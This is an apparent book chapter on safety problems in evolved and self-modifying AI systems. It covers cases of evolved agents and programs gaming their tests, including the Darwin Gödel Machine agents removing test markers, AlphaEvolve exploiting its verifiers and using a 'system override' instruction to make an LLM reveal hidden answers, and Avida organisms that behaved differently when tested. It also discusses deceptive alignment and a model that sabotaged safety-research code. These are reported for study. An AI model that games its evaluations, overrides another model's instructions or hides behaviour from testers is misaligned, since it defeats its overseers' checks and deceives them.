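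Once the operator is a program, the kind of change matters more than the size. In the ten-bit problem, the operator can only flip bits, however long the search runs. An agent that rewrites Python code can in principle give its descendants any procedure a computer can carry out. Testing the first agent shows which modifications it tends to make, but not which ones its descendants will make after they have rewritten the code that generates modifications.

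A designer can avoid this by enforcing the limit from outside. If the central loop rejects every step size above 2, no lineage can evolve a larger one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the sandbox and the time limits were outside the agents, and Zhang and colleagues report no case in which an agent got past them. The rule against changing the markers, however, was only an instruction. The agents could modify the code that wrote the markers, and the rule failed within two generations.

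Heritable mutation doesn't automatically lead to ever larger changes. In Avida, selection made lineages more conservative than the researchers wanted. But the evolved mutation rate depended on the shape of the problem, which a designer usually won't know, so she can't use this result to predict the limits in advance. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection also directly favours more capable modification, through the benchmark score.

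### How much has stayed outside the loop?

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change three important parts of the system: the language model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. This narrows the control problem considerably. The experiment was therefore a breeder scenario, since people set the criterion and a fixed program did all the copying. An agent could get more descendants only by scoring well or by interfering with the evidence for its score.

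The fixed language model also limits how clever the modifications can be, but only until someone installs a better model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, its score rose without further evolution. They and Sakana AI both list retraining the model as future work. Evolution has already contributed indirectly to model training, since AlphaEvolve found code that sped up the training of Gemini.

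Some systems now change the other two parts as well. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators, and Dream-RSI changes its policy for exploring. If evaluators evolve with the agents, people can no longer assume that a rising score means progress towards a goal they chose, because what the score measures may have changed. They would need a separate test that neither the agents nor the evaluators can affect.

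*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* gives a more general reason not to expect too much of self-modification. It separates the parts that a system can change, such as its code and archive, from outside resources, such as calls to a language model and feedback from tests. As long as those resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with the same access could simulate the whole process, including every rewrite, so self-modification doesn't let a system compute anything that was impossible before. But the argument doesn't address how quickly a system reaches a result, and the simulating program would still have to work through the rewrites to determine their outcome. As with a universal cellular automaton, knowing the starting rules completely may not help anyone predict the result.

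In the experiments so far, lineages have discarded limits they could change when doing so raised the score. These results do not show that evolving systems escape their designers' limits in general. Researchers decide which parts of each system it cannot change, often for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the choice of parents fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they describe letting the agents modify both as a promising direction for future work.

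## Why do evolved systems exploit their tests, and why are they hard to understand?

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by leaving out the markers its test relied on. Researchers had seen evolutionary algorithms exploit their tests in similar ways for decades. These algorithms keep whatever scores well, so if a candidate can score well without doing the task, the search may find that candidate first and build on it.

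### Selection acts only on the score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that turned their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he defined fitness as average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to get further.

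Suppose a creature is a rigid tower 10 metres tall, with its centre of mass 5 metres up. When it topples, that centre moves about 5 metres sideways, which over ten seconds earns it a score of half a metre per second. A creature with half-formed legs that twitches on the spot scores almost nothing. The program therefore copies the tower, and mutations that make it taller raise the score again. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the program began to reward movement.

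The number Sims's program computed didn't match what he wanted. The program copied falling towers because they scored well, which is the same reason it would have copied good walkers. The creatures had no information about the test, so they couldn't cheat in the usual sense of knowing what a test is for and choosing to get round it. A designer therefore can't rule out this kind of failure by showing that a system is too simple to have a motive.

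Exploits also tend to be easier to reach than real solutions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a lamp. The textbook design steers with small, balanced corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the lamp in loops. A very large share of possible genotypes produce spinning, while only a few produce the textbook behaviour. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and it even worked better at high speed. But for the same reason, evolution is more likely to find a loophole that many genotypes can exploit than a real solution that only a few can produce.

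### Faults in the simulator and the measure

Sims also tried to evolve swimming creatures. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, and its errors built up when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small parts quickly and used the free energy from these errors to move through the water at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. The steps were then so long that the creatures' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that pushed them out again made the creatures vibrate across the floor.

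People might not notice a simulator's errors in ordinary use. But an evolutionary search runs the simulator thousands of times and multiplies any candidate that benefits from an error, so exploiting a rare error can become normal behaviour in the population.

Programs can exploit their tests too. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score.

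Fixing one loophole can expose another. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, so he rewarded the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height gained by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and the scores of some creatures rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy top on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

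### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria found a more troubling case in Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which mutation rates had evolved to be too low. He wanted to study how organisms withstand frequent mutations, and faster copying would have complicated the study. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

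Copying rates stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked dead in the test and passed it.

He changed the test to draw its inputs at random from the same distribution as the main environment. This helped, but the rates still rose, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. If an organism performs a task with probability p, the chance that it skips the task in the test and performs it on the next occasion is p × (1 − p). This is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. The system tested only new mutants, so an organism that passed once could then leave exact copies that faced no test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, in real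 time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

An Avida organism is a short program that contains nothing about Ofria or his purpose, even though this behaviour looks like deception. His filter deleted the organisms that copied themselves quickly in the test, so the only fast copiers left were those that did not copy quickly there. A test that decides which candidates survive is part of the selection, and it can favour concealment even if nothing in the population understands concealment.

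### What the stories can't show

Lehman and colleagues asked for such stories on mailing lists and presented 32 of the 90 they received. They think a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers. But a collection of the best stories doesn't show how often searches fail, because nobody counted the ones that went well. Some of the stories are not about exploits. In one, a six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, which the researchers thought was impossible, and it turned over and walked on its elbows.

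Published papers have the opposite bias. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that researchers see a bad fitness function as their own mistake, so they fix it before the main experiment and often don't report it. The stories come from many laboratories over more than twenty years, so anyone running an evolutionary search should expect exploits, but nobody can calculate from them how likely a given project is to have one.

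### A circuit without a clock

Evolved systems can also be hard to understand, even when they do exactly what the designer wanted. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known case, an electronic circuit evolved to tell two tones apart. Thompson used a chip that software can rewire. It has 64 × 64 cells, each of which computes a simple logical function of signals from its neighbours. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which was described by an 1,800-bit genotype.

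The circuit had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, where the tones were square waves of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

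The search began with 50 random genotypes. The program loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and rewarded a large difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The first scoring formula had a loophole, because a small measurement effect gave points to circuits that simply connected the input to the output. The search could not get past these circuits, so Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero.

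At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. After 650 generations the output was mostly steady for the slower tone, and after about 4,100 the last errors were gone. In between, the output had shapes that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital engineer.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first removed everything that had no path of wires to the output, which left about half of the cells and connections. He then froze cells at constant values, one at a time, and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, including some that he had removed in the first step. Freezing one of those cells badly damaged the circuit's performance, although the cell's own output went nowhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply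 or through electromagnetic coupling. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a later finding that the timing relied on a subtle electrical property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", which changed the delays inside the circuit depending on the tone.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a fixed rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output signals, even noise, to get the search started.

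Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target rate. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope. Apparently they were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds in which the program sampled the output. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The circuits could score well this way because of the partial reward, without which the search would not have been possible.

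The working oscillators were also hard to explain. Bird and Layzell describe a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but instruments could reach only their inputs and outputs.

### Why evolved designs resist analysis and transfer badly

Thompson explains why evolved circuits are hard to understand by comparing evolution with ordinary design. An engineer divides a system into parts she can understand separately, restricts how they affect one another, and builds larger units from them. In a digital circuit, for example, a clock makes the cells wait until their signals have settled, so she can treat every voltage as a one or a zero. Without these restrictions, she couldn't work out what the circuit will do. A search that tests only the final output doesn't need them, so its circuits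 can use any physical effect in the chip, and anyone who wants to explain such a circuit has to consider all of those effects.

The same freedom ties a circuit to the place where it evolved, because its design can come to depend on effects that happened to be present there.

| Circuit | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's | Temperature rose from about 31°C to 43°C | The output for the faster tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts |
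| Thompson's | Temperature fell to 23.5°C | The output for the slower tone sometimes rose to 5 volts |
| Thompson's | Same design on another part of the same chip | Fitness fell by about 7% |
| Layzell's | New transistors of the same type | The rate changed by up to 30% |
| Layzell's | Someone unplugged the oscilloscope | An early circuit stopped working |
| Layzell's | Someone disconnected a soldering iron nearby | Some oscillators stopped |

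These failures are milder than some retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the specific temperatures of his laboratory, but Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, a different circuit from that population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and voltages. This should help with any condition the designer thinks to vary, but most designers would miss one like the soldering iron.

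How hard an evolved system is to understand also depends on what it is made of. Google DeepMind (2025) says the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is readable code that engineers can debug. Bird and Layzell note that constraining the search would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but would lose the unconventional designs that made the method attractive. A developer can therefore often get a readable result by choosing a more restrictive encoding, but may have to give up some performance.

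### Lehman's five safety problems

Lehman's 2019 account puts both difficulties into a wider framework. He examines how five safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues described for machine learning in 2016 each arise when evolution produces the controller of an office-cleaning robot.

The robot may cause harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way to a stain, if the fitness function doesn't penalize this. It may exploit the reward by making new messes to clean up. Inspecting every candidate carefully is impractical, so the designer may settle for a quick glance at the room, which favors candidates that hide dirt under the rug. Exploration is dangerous because a mutated copy of a safe controller may be unsafe, and the damage happens before the score can reflect it. The robot may also meet situations that it never met during evolution, as Thompson's circuit did when the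 temperature changed.

Lehman mainly argues that evolutionary robotics had avoided most of these problems by design. Its simulated worlds usually contained little beyond walls and the objects needed for the task, so the robots had nothing to break. Researchers also often tested a robot only in the situations in which it had evolved, so nobody knew how it would behave elsewhere. Safe behavior in such worlds is weak evidence that a robot would be safe in an office. Lehman suggests that people could judge candidates themselves, though they soon tire of it, and that evolution could generate varied situations for testing other AI systems.

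### Exploited verifiers in AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes several flaws that AlphaEvolve exploited in its verifiers, the programs that score its solutions. Some verifiers checked a condition only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the verifier checks its value only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) passes because it is zero at every whole number, but it is negative everywhere in between.

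In a blog post reproduced as *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding such exploits. He mentions a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first verifier accepted approximately equal distances. A verifier like that can accept corners crowded into almost the same spot, because their distances from any other corner are nearly identical.

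The evolved programs could also exploit other language models. In a guessing game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the answer. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function, but some phrasings made it repeat the function anyway. Competition among the best programs then depended on how quickly they could trick it into doing so. The researchers restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped it from revealing the function, though its answers were often wrong.

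In another experiment, selection moved away from a correct solution. AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle about three guards, some of whom may lie, and three doors that hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. It quickly found questions that guarantee the $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the guards were played by cheap language models that misunderstood the complicated questions, so the correct strategy earned only $83 on average. Rewording the questions raised this to $94. The language model that writes AlphaEvolve's mutations then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" with text that overrides a model's instructions. The final program told a guard that a system override required it to tell the truth, and earned the full $110.

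Sims's creatures contained no information about their test, but here the mutation operator was a language model that had a description of the task and wrote out a plan to get round its rules. Whether the model intends anything by such a plan is a separate question, but a search with this kind of operator doesn't depend on random mutation to find a loophole.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36. But a correct result could still be narrower than what the researchers requested. For one tiling problem, they asked for a method that works for a grid of any size but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. The evolved program was optimal for those sizes and unreliable for others.

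### Newer evidence on how common exploits are

Later work suggests that exploits are routine when language models write the mutations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, calls them a frequent failure. One user's program defined a new kind of list in which "length" had a different meaning. AlphaEvolve's developers had collected common exploit patterns in a prompt for a second AI system, which reviews each experiment before it starts. This review caught many problems in advance, but exploits still often appeared during runs.

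*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five scoring programs. Three accepted solutions that skipped most of the task, and another accepted a working program that misreported its results. On one task, the top-scoring program from each of the three methods compared was an exploit. These counts cover only five tasks, but they are better evidence than a collection of stories because they include the scorer that had no such problem.

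*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) used evolution to improve computer systems, and found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model mutating the programs could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. One task was to spread work evenly among the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large model. A program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the programs had to choose which entries of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator did not check whether they stayed within the memory limit, and a program that exceeded it won. Once the researchers knew of the gap, they closed it with a one-line check.

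### Don't gradient-trained systems do the same?

Systems trained with gradients also exploit their tests. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes language models that learned machine-learning tasks through reinforcement learning. Some of them shuffled the sample answer file that came with a task and submitted it as their solution. Evolution and gradient training share this problem because both push a system towards a higher score, and the score only approximates what people want. Large trained networks are also hard to understand.

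Evolution can benefit from abrupt failures, such as a deleted file or a crashed opponent, because it doesn't need slopes. This distinguishes it from training on labelled examples with a smooth loss function, but not from reinforcement learning, which also tries things out in its surroundings without calculating slopes through them. The physical side of Thompson's circuit is a clearer difference. A network trained in ordinary digital arithmetic can't come to depend on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells, because the computer's designers have worked to keep such effects out of the result.

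Evolution and reinforcement learning can both settle on an exploit, but evolution does so by copying the candidates that use it, while reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts one model. Suppose a program keeps the best 20 of 100 candidates, and each leaves four offspring that inherit its features. A single candidate with an unbeatable exploit becomes 5 in the next round and 25 in the one after. These fill all 20 surviving places, so the third round consists entirely of its descendants. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that in the worst run on one task, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same danger and has a second agent inspect each candidate before it can become a parent.

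Few studies directly compare how much evolution and reinforcement learning exploit their tests, and their results conflict. On the Atari game Q*bert, a standard test for reinforcement learning, an evolution strategy found a bug that even developers of the original game had not known about, raising the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. But the evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues avoided the short nonsense that reinforcement learning sometimes produced. One game and one reward are not enough to show which method exploits its tests more. Lehman wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether evolution raises different safety problems from gradient training. Answering that question would require giving both methods the same flawed tests and the same amount of computation, then counting the exploits.

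## Does selection for a goal produce a system that has that goal?

The falling towers in Sims's simulation had no goals, so he could correct their behaviour by changing how they were scored. An evolved system that learns and plans might pursue goals of its own, and these could differ from the fitness function even if the function had no loopholes. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, but people want food, sex, friendship and many other things, and often use contraception.

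### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, described the pattern in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Taste buds still work the same way in countries where calories are so plentiful that they do harm. Yudkowsky says that someone deliberately trying to spread her genes would eat a cookie only if she was starving.

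He compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. The designer had a purpose in mind, but that purpose is not part of the tool, and a Phillips-head screwdriver doesn't change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, taste buds exist because people who liked sugar reproduced successfully, but the taste buds contain no aim of reproducing.

The term "adaptation-executers" comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They meant that an animal carries out behaviour that worked for its ancestors rather than calculating what would work now. In a passage that LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes, they explain that natural selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to its current situation. Selection acts only through which individuals leave descendants, so a taste for cheeseburgers can outlast its usefulness by many generations.

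Contraception is another example. The desire for sex became common because, for most of human history, it regularly led to children. Couples who use contraception satisfy that desire without having children. If AI follows the same pattern, a designer who breeds systems for a high score may get systems that pursue something else, which happened to go with a high score while they were evolving.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

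*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave this argument the vocabulary that most researchers now use. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching.

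The process that selects a system, whether training or evolution, is the base optimiser, and the criterion it selects by is the base objective. Sometimes the selected system also runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser and call its own criterion the mesa-objective. For humans, evolution is the base optimiser and the brain is the mesa-optimiser. Plants also evolved, but a plant has no mesa-objective because it only carries out responses that selection built in.

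The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the designer wants. Sims had an outer alignment problem, because average speed was the wrong measure of walking. Contraception is an example of an inner alignment problem, because people use it to avoid the reproduction that evolution selected for.

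Two lines of mathematics show where the gap comes from:

θ* = the θ that maximises the expected value of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the behaviour π that maximises the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ stands for the settings of the mesa-optimiser, such as the weights of a network. The base optimiser compares settings by the behaviour they produce, and O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour during evolution get the same score, so selection can't favour one over the other.

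Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will do equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that looks for red things will go to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call this agent pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective, reaching doors, on the training data but not in general. Its skill at navigating mazes may carry over perfectly, so it would competently reach the wrong object.

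### Why selection may favour a substitute goal

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect selection to favor a substitute goal, or proxy, over the right one, rather than leave the outcome to chance.

One reason evolution gave humans proxies for spreading their genes, rather than that goal itself, is that proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of having children twenty years later. Because she evolved to feel pain, she avoids the injury without that calculation. A proxy can also be shorter to describe. Pain and sweetness relate directly to sensory input, whereas a desire to spread DNA would have required an innate model of genetics, because early humans had no way to discover DNA.

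Any search that improves a system in small steps will also tend to find an agent that pursues a proxy before it finds one that pursues the base objective through that proxy, because the first agent is simpler. The first needs to know how its actions affect the proxy, while the second also needs to know how the proxy affects the base objective.

They describe two cleaning robots that would both score well in training. One has the goal of sweeping dusty floors, which keeps the floors clean during training. If it later gets a chance to scatter the dust it has collected, it will do that and sweep again. The other has the goal of collecting dust in its vacuum cleaner, and eventually empties a potted plant to get more. Hubinger and colleagues are most worried by "deceptive alignment", in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own goal. Good behaviour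 during selection would then be no evidence about the system's goal.

All of this depends on a mesa-optimiser appearing, and Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions for that are very poorly understood. They also warn in a footnote that the comparison with evolution won't hold up under close scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

### What evolution sets and what experience sets

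Selection fixes the responses of very simple animals directly, which leaves little room for goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how, as animals became more complicated, evolution supplied drives such as hunger, and the animals worked out how to satisfy them where they lived. Human genes produce hunger, for example, but don't specify opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

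This division of labour has an advantage for evolution. *Learning and evolution* points out that selection gets only one number per lifetime, the count of offspring, while the animal receives information through its senses all the time. That information gives little direct indication of how well the animal is doing, but evolution can make it useful by building in signals, such as pain and pleasure, that let the animal learn from its sensations.

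An evolved learner therefore has two levels. Evolution shapes the innate rewards and the rules of learning, and experience then shapes what the individual wants. The designer sets only the fitness function and the world, so the system can depart from her purpose at either level. The innate reward may differ from the fitness function, and the individual's learned wants may differ from the innate reward. For example, someone with an innate liking for praise might grow up wanting to be a violinist and keep practising when nobody is listening.

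### A simulation with inherited goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman built a small version of this arrangement to test whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback (*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, 1992). They wrote no fitness function. Their agents lived in a simulated world with plants to eat and predators that followed fixed rules, and reproduced when they gathered enough energy.

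Each agent inherited two neural networks. The action network took in what the agent sensed and chose its next move. The evaluation network used the same information to rate the agent's situation with a single number. The evaluation network stayed fixed for the agent's life. A learning rule changed the action network's inherited weights whenever the rating rose or fell.

For example, suppose an evaluation network gives 0.4 to an empty field and 0.7 to a field with a plant. When the agent steps towards a plant, its evaluation rises by 0.3, and the learning rule makes that move more likely next time. If a mutation gives predators 0.7 instead, the same rule will train the agent to walk up to predators. The learning rule cannot detect the mistake, so only the early deaths of such agents can remove the mutation.

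Populations with both learning and evolution were more successful than those with only one. An agent that inherited a liking for plants learned to eat and had offspring that inherited the same liking. In this limited sense, selection did produce useful goals without anyone specifying them.

Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit and traced how its genes changed. Early on, selection preserved the genes that made the evaluation network rate plants as good, because young agents still had to learn to eat. Later, agents inherited an action network that already produced the right moves at birth. Selection then preserved the genes for that network, and the genes for the evaluation network were freer to drift. Good inborn actions could protect a bad evaluation network from selection, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. The population eventually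 died out.

So the inherited goals lasted while they were useful. This matters to anyone who hopes to check an evolved system by watching it. An agent with good inborn habits and a faulty evaluation network behaves well at first, but the more it learns, the more its behaviour will follow the faulty evaluation.

These agents were very simple and couldn't plan. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser includes a learning rule that improves a network against an internal objective, so the simulation contains an evolved mesa-optimiser whose objective nobody wrote. The simulation doesn't show how often a more capable system would end up with the wrong goals.

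### Trained agents that pursued the wrong thing

Later experiments directly tested agents' goals in new settings, but these agents were trained by gradient methods rather than evolved. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known set in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping skillfully over obstacles.

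In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it could never use. This looks much like the taste for sugar, in that the agent came to pursue keys for their own sake after training in which they were always useful as a means.

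The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the agents headed for it much more reliably. But designers can remove a misleading correlation from the training levels only if they have thought of it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both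 cases, so it didn't by itself determine what the model learned.

These results show that a system can score well in training and then competently pursue something else, but not that this is the normal outcome. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, the character Simplicia objects that people routinely train deep networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The coin experiment was also designed to produce this failure, since the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

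### Pope's reply: people are not deployed apes

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, wants to drop the comparison between evolution and AI training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of natural selection.

Pope thinks the leap in human abilities had a cause that AI training doesn't share. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, death erased nearly everything an individual had learned. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Some other animals also pass on what they learn, so the contrast is less sharp than Pope makes it. AI developers don't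 run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then adjust the starting point once, so they can't produce a similar leap by starting to keep what was learned.

Pope separately argues that ancestral and modern humans are like two training runs in different environments, whereas the usual story treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. A modern person starts with a newborn's brain and learns from rewards in the modern world all her life, so it is unsurprising that she turns out differently from her ancestors. A language model that someone trains and then uses is one system in two settings, so human history is no evidence of how far its goals will shift.

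This is a good reason not to use human evolution to forecast how gradient-trained models will behave. But inner alignment can still fail in such models. The coin and key experiments found this failure directly, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

### What did selection actually select?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, questions the premise that evolution selected people for fitness. Biologists use inclusive genetic fitness to measure how strongly selection favours a trait. This measure counts an individual's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives who share its genes. The traits that selection favours change with the environment. Birds in England ate the more visible peppered moths, so selection favoured light moths on clean trees and dark ones on sooty trees, then light ones again when the air improved. Someone who breeds pale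 moths because she likes them is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say she is aiming for fitness.

Seen this way, people have kept the goals that selection gave them. Most still want children and work hard to keep them alive. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of the people polled neither had children nor wanted any. Even before contraception, sex did not reliably lead to descendants. Many foraging societies limited family size by infanticide, so raising children always took a separate desire to care for them, and people have always weighed that desire against others. Sotala concludes that an AI selected consistently for one thing might keep its goal better than people did, because selection gave people a mixture of goals.

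Critics of this reply accept most of the facts, but say the argument only ever required old desires to have new consequences, not new desires to appear. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they now lead people to eradicate diseases, which observing early humans would not have suggested. Sotala agrees that nobody can count on a drive to keep serving its original purpose when circumstances change. The two sides still disagree about how much behaviour is likely to change, and human history gives no clear measure of that.

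### Are humans a success by evolution's standard?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further, arguing that if intelligence regularly escaped the goals of selection, the fossil record should contain species that became too intelligent to reproduce. It shows no sign of them, such as ruins of dinosaur cities. Humans now number about eight billion, far more than all the other great apes combined, so intelligence has greatly helped humans reproduce.

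One answer is that a system can succeed at what it was selected for without having that as its goal. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks readers to imagine giving up their enjoyment of what they see in exchange for more descendants. A fitness optimiser would accept, but most people would refuse, and not because they had calculated how many grandchildren they would have. Soares grants that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since evolution would probably have found it already, but he thinks that living as a human is still nothing like living as a fitness optimiser.

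The record of success is also limited evidence. Only one species has developed advanced technology, so the lack of ruins from earlier ones is weak evidence about what usually happens to such species. Reliable contraception has been widespread for only two or three generations, and the birth rate in more than half of all countries is now too low to replace the population. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and that humans are a tiny part of its output. A general claim about what selection produces should therefore draw on other species as well as humans.

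The two sides of this dispute imply different dangers for an engineer. If Soares is right, a system can satisfy the fitness function for a long time without having it as a goal. If humans do count as a success, selection succeeded at making copies of genes, which would reassure the engineer only if the number of copies was what she cared about.

### Which replies hold when the AI is evolved?

Pope says developers would repeat evolution's failure only if they built an inner learner whose objective left out human values, gave it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He calls this an insane way to build AI. His reply depends on nobody building AI this way, so it is much less reassuring about proposals to evolve the learner itself.

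Clune proposes a search for learning algorithms in which each candidate would start afresh, learn for a long time and then receive a score. Pope blames this two-level process for the gap between human values and fitness, which he calls "near-total" and easy to predict. In such a system, his distinction between two training runs is no longer a reason to reject the comparison with biology. Suppose a company evolves a genotype in simulated worlds, then grows a new individual from it and lets it learn in a real office. Like a modern human, that individual is a new training run in a new environment, so the comparison describes what the company has done.

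The remaining conditions are matters of degree that designers can influence. Pope notes that one well-known method with two levels of learning used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer one, and that later researchers could remove nearly all of the inner part. Byrnes's argument about computation implies that this ratio would be far higher in a search over learners that each need a human lifetime of experience. A designer can also let offspring inherit what their parents learned, as POET did when it copied trained walkers to new courses. Selection then acts on the learned behaviour itself, and the next generation does not have to learn it from scratch.

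Many current evolutionary systems avoid the problem for a simpler reason. FunSearch evolves short programs that don't learn, and the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine all use the same fixed language model. The evolutionary search didn't shape any goals that model has, so the evidence from trained systems applies to it.

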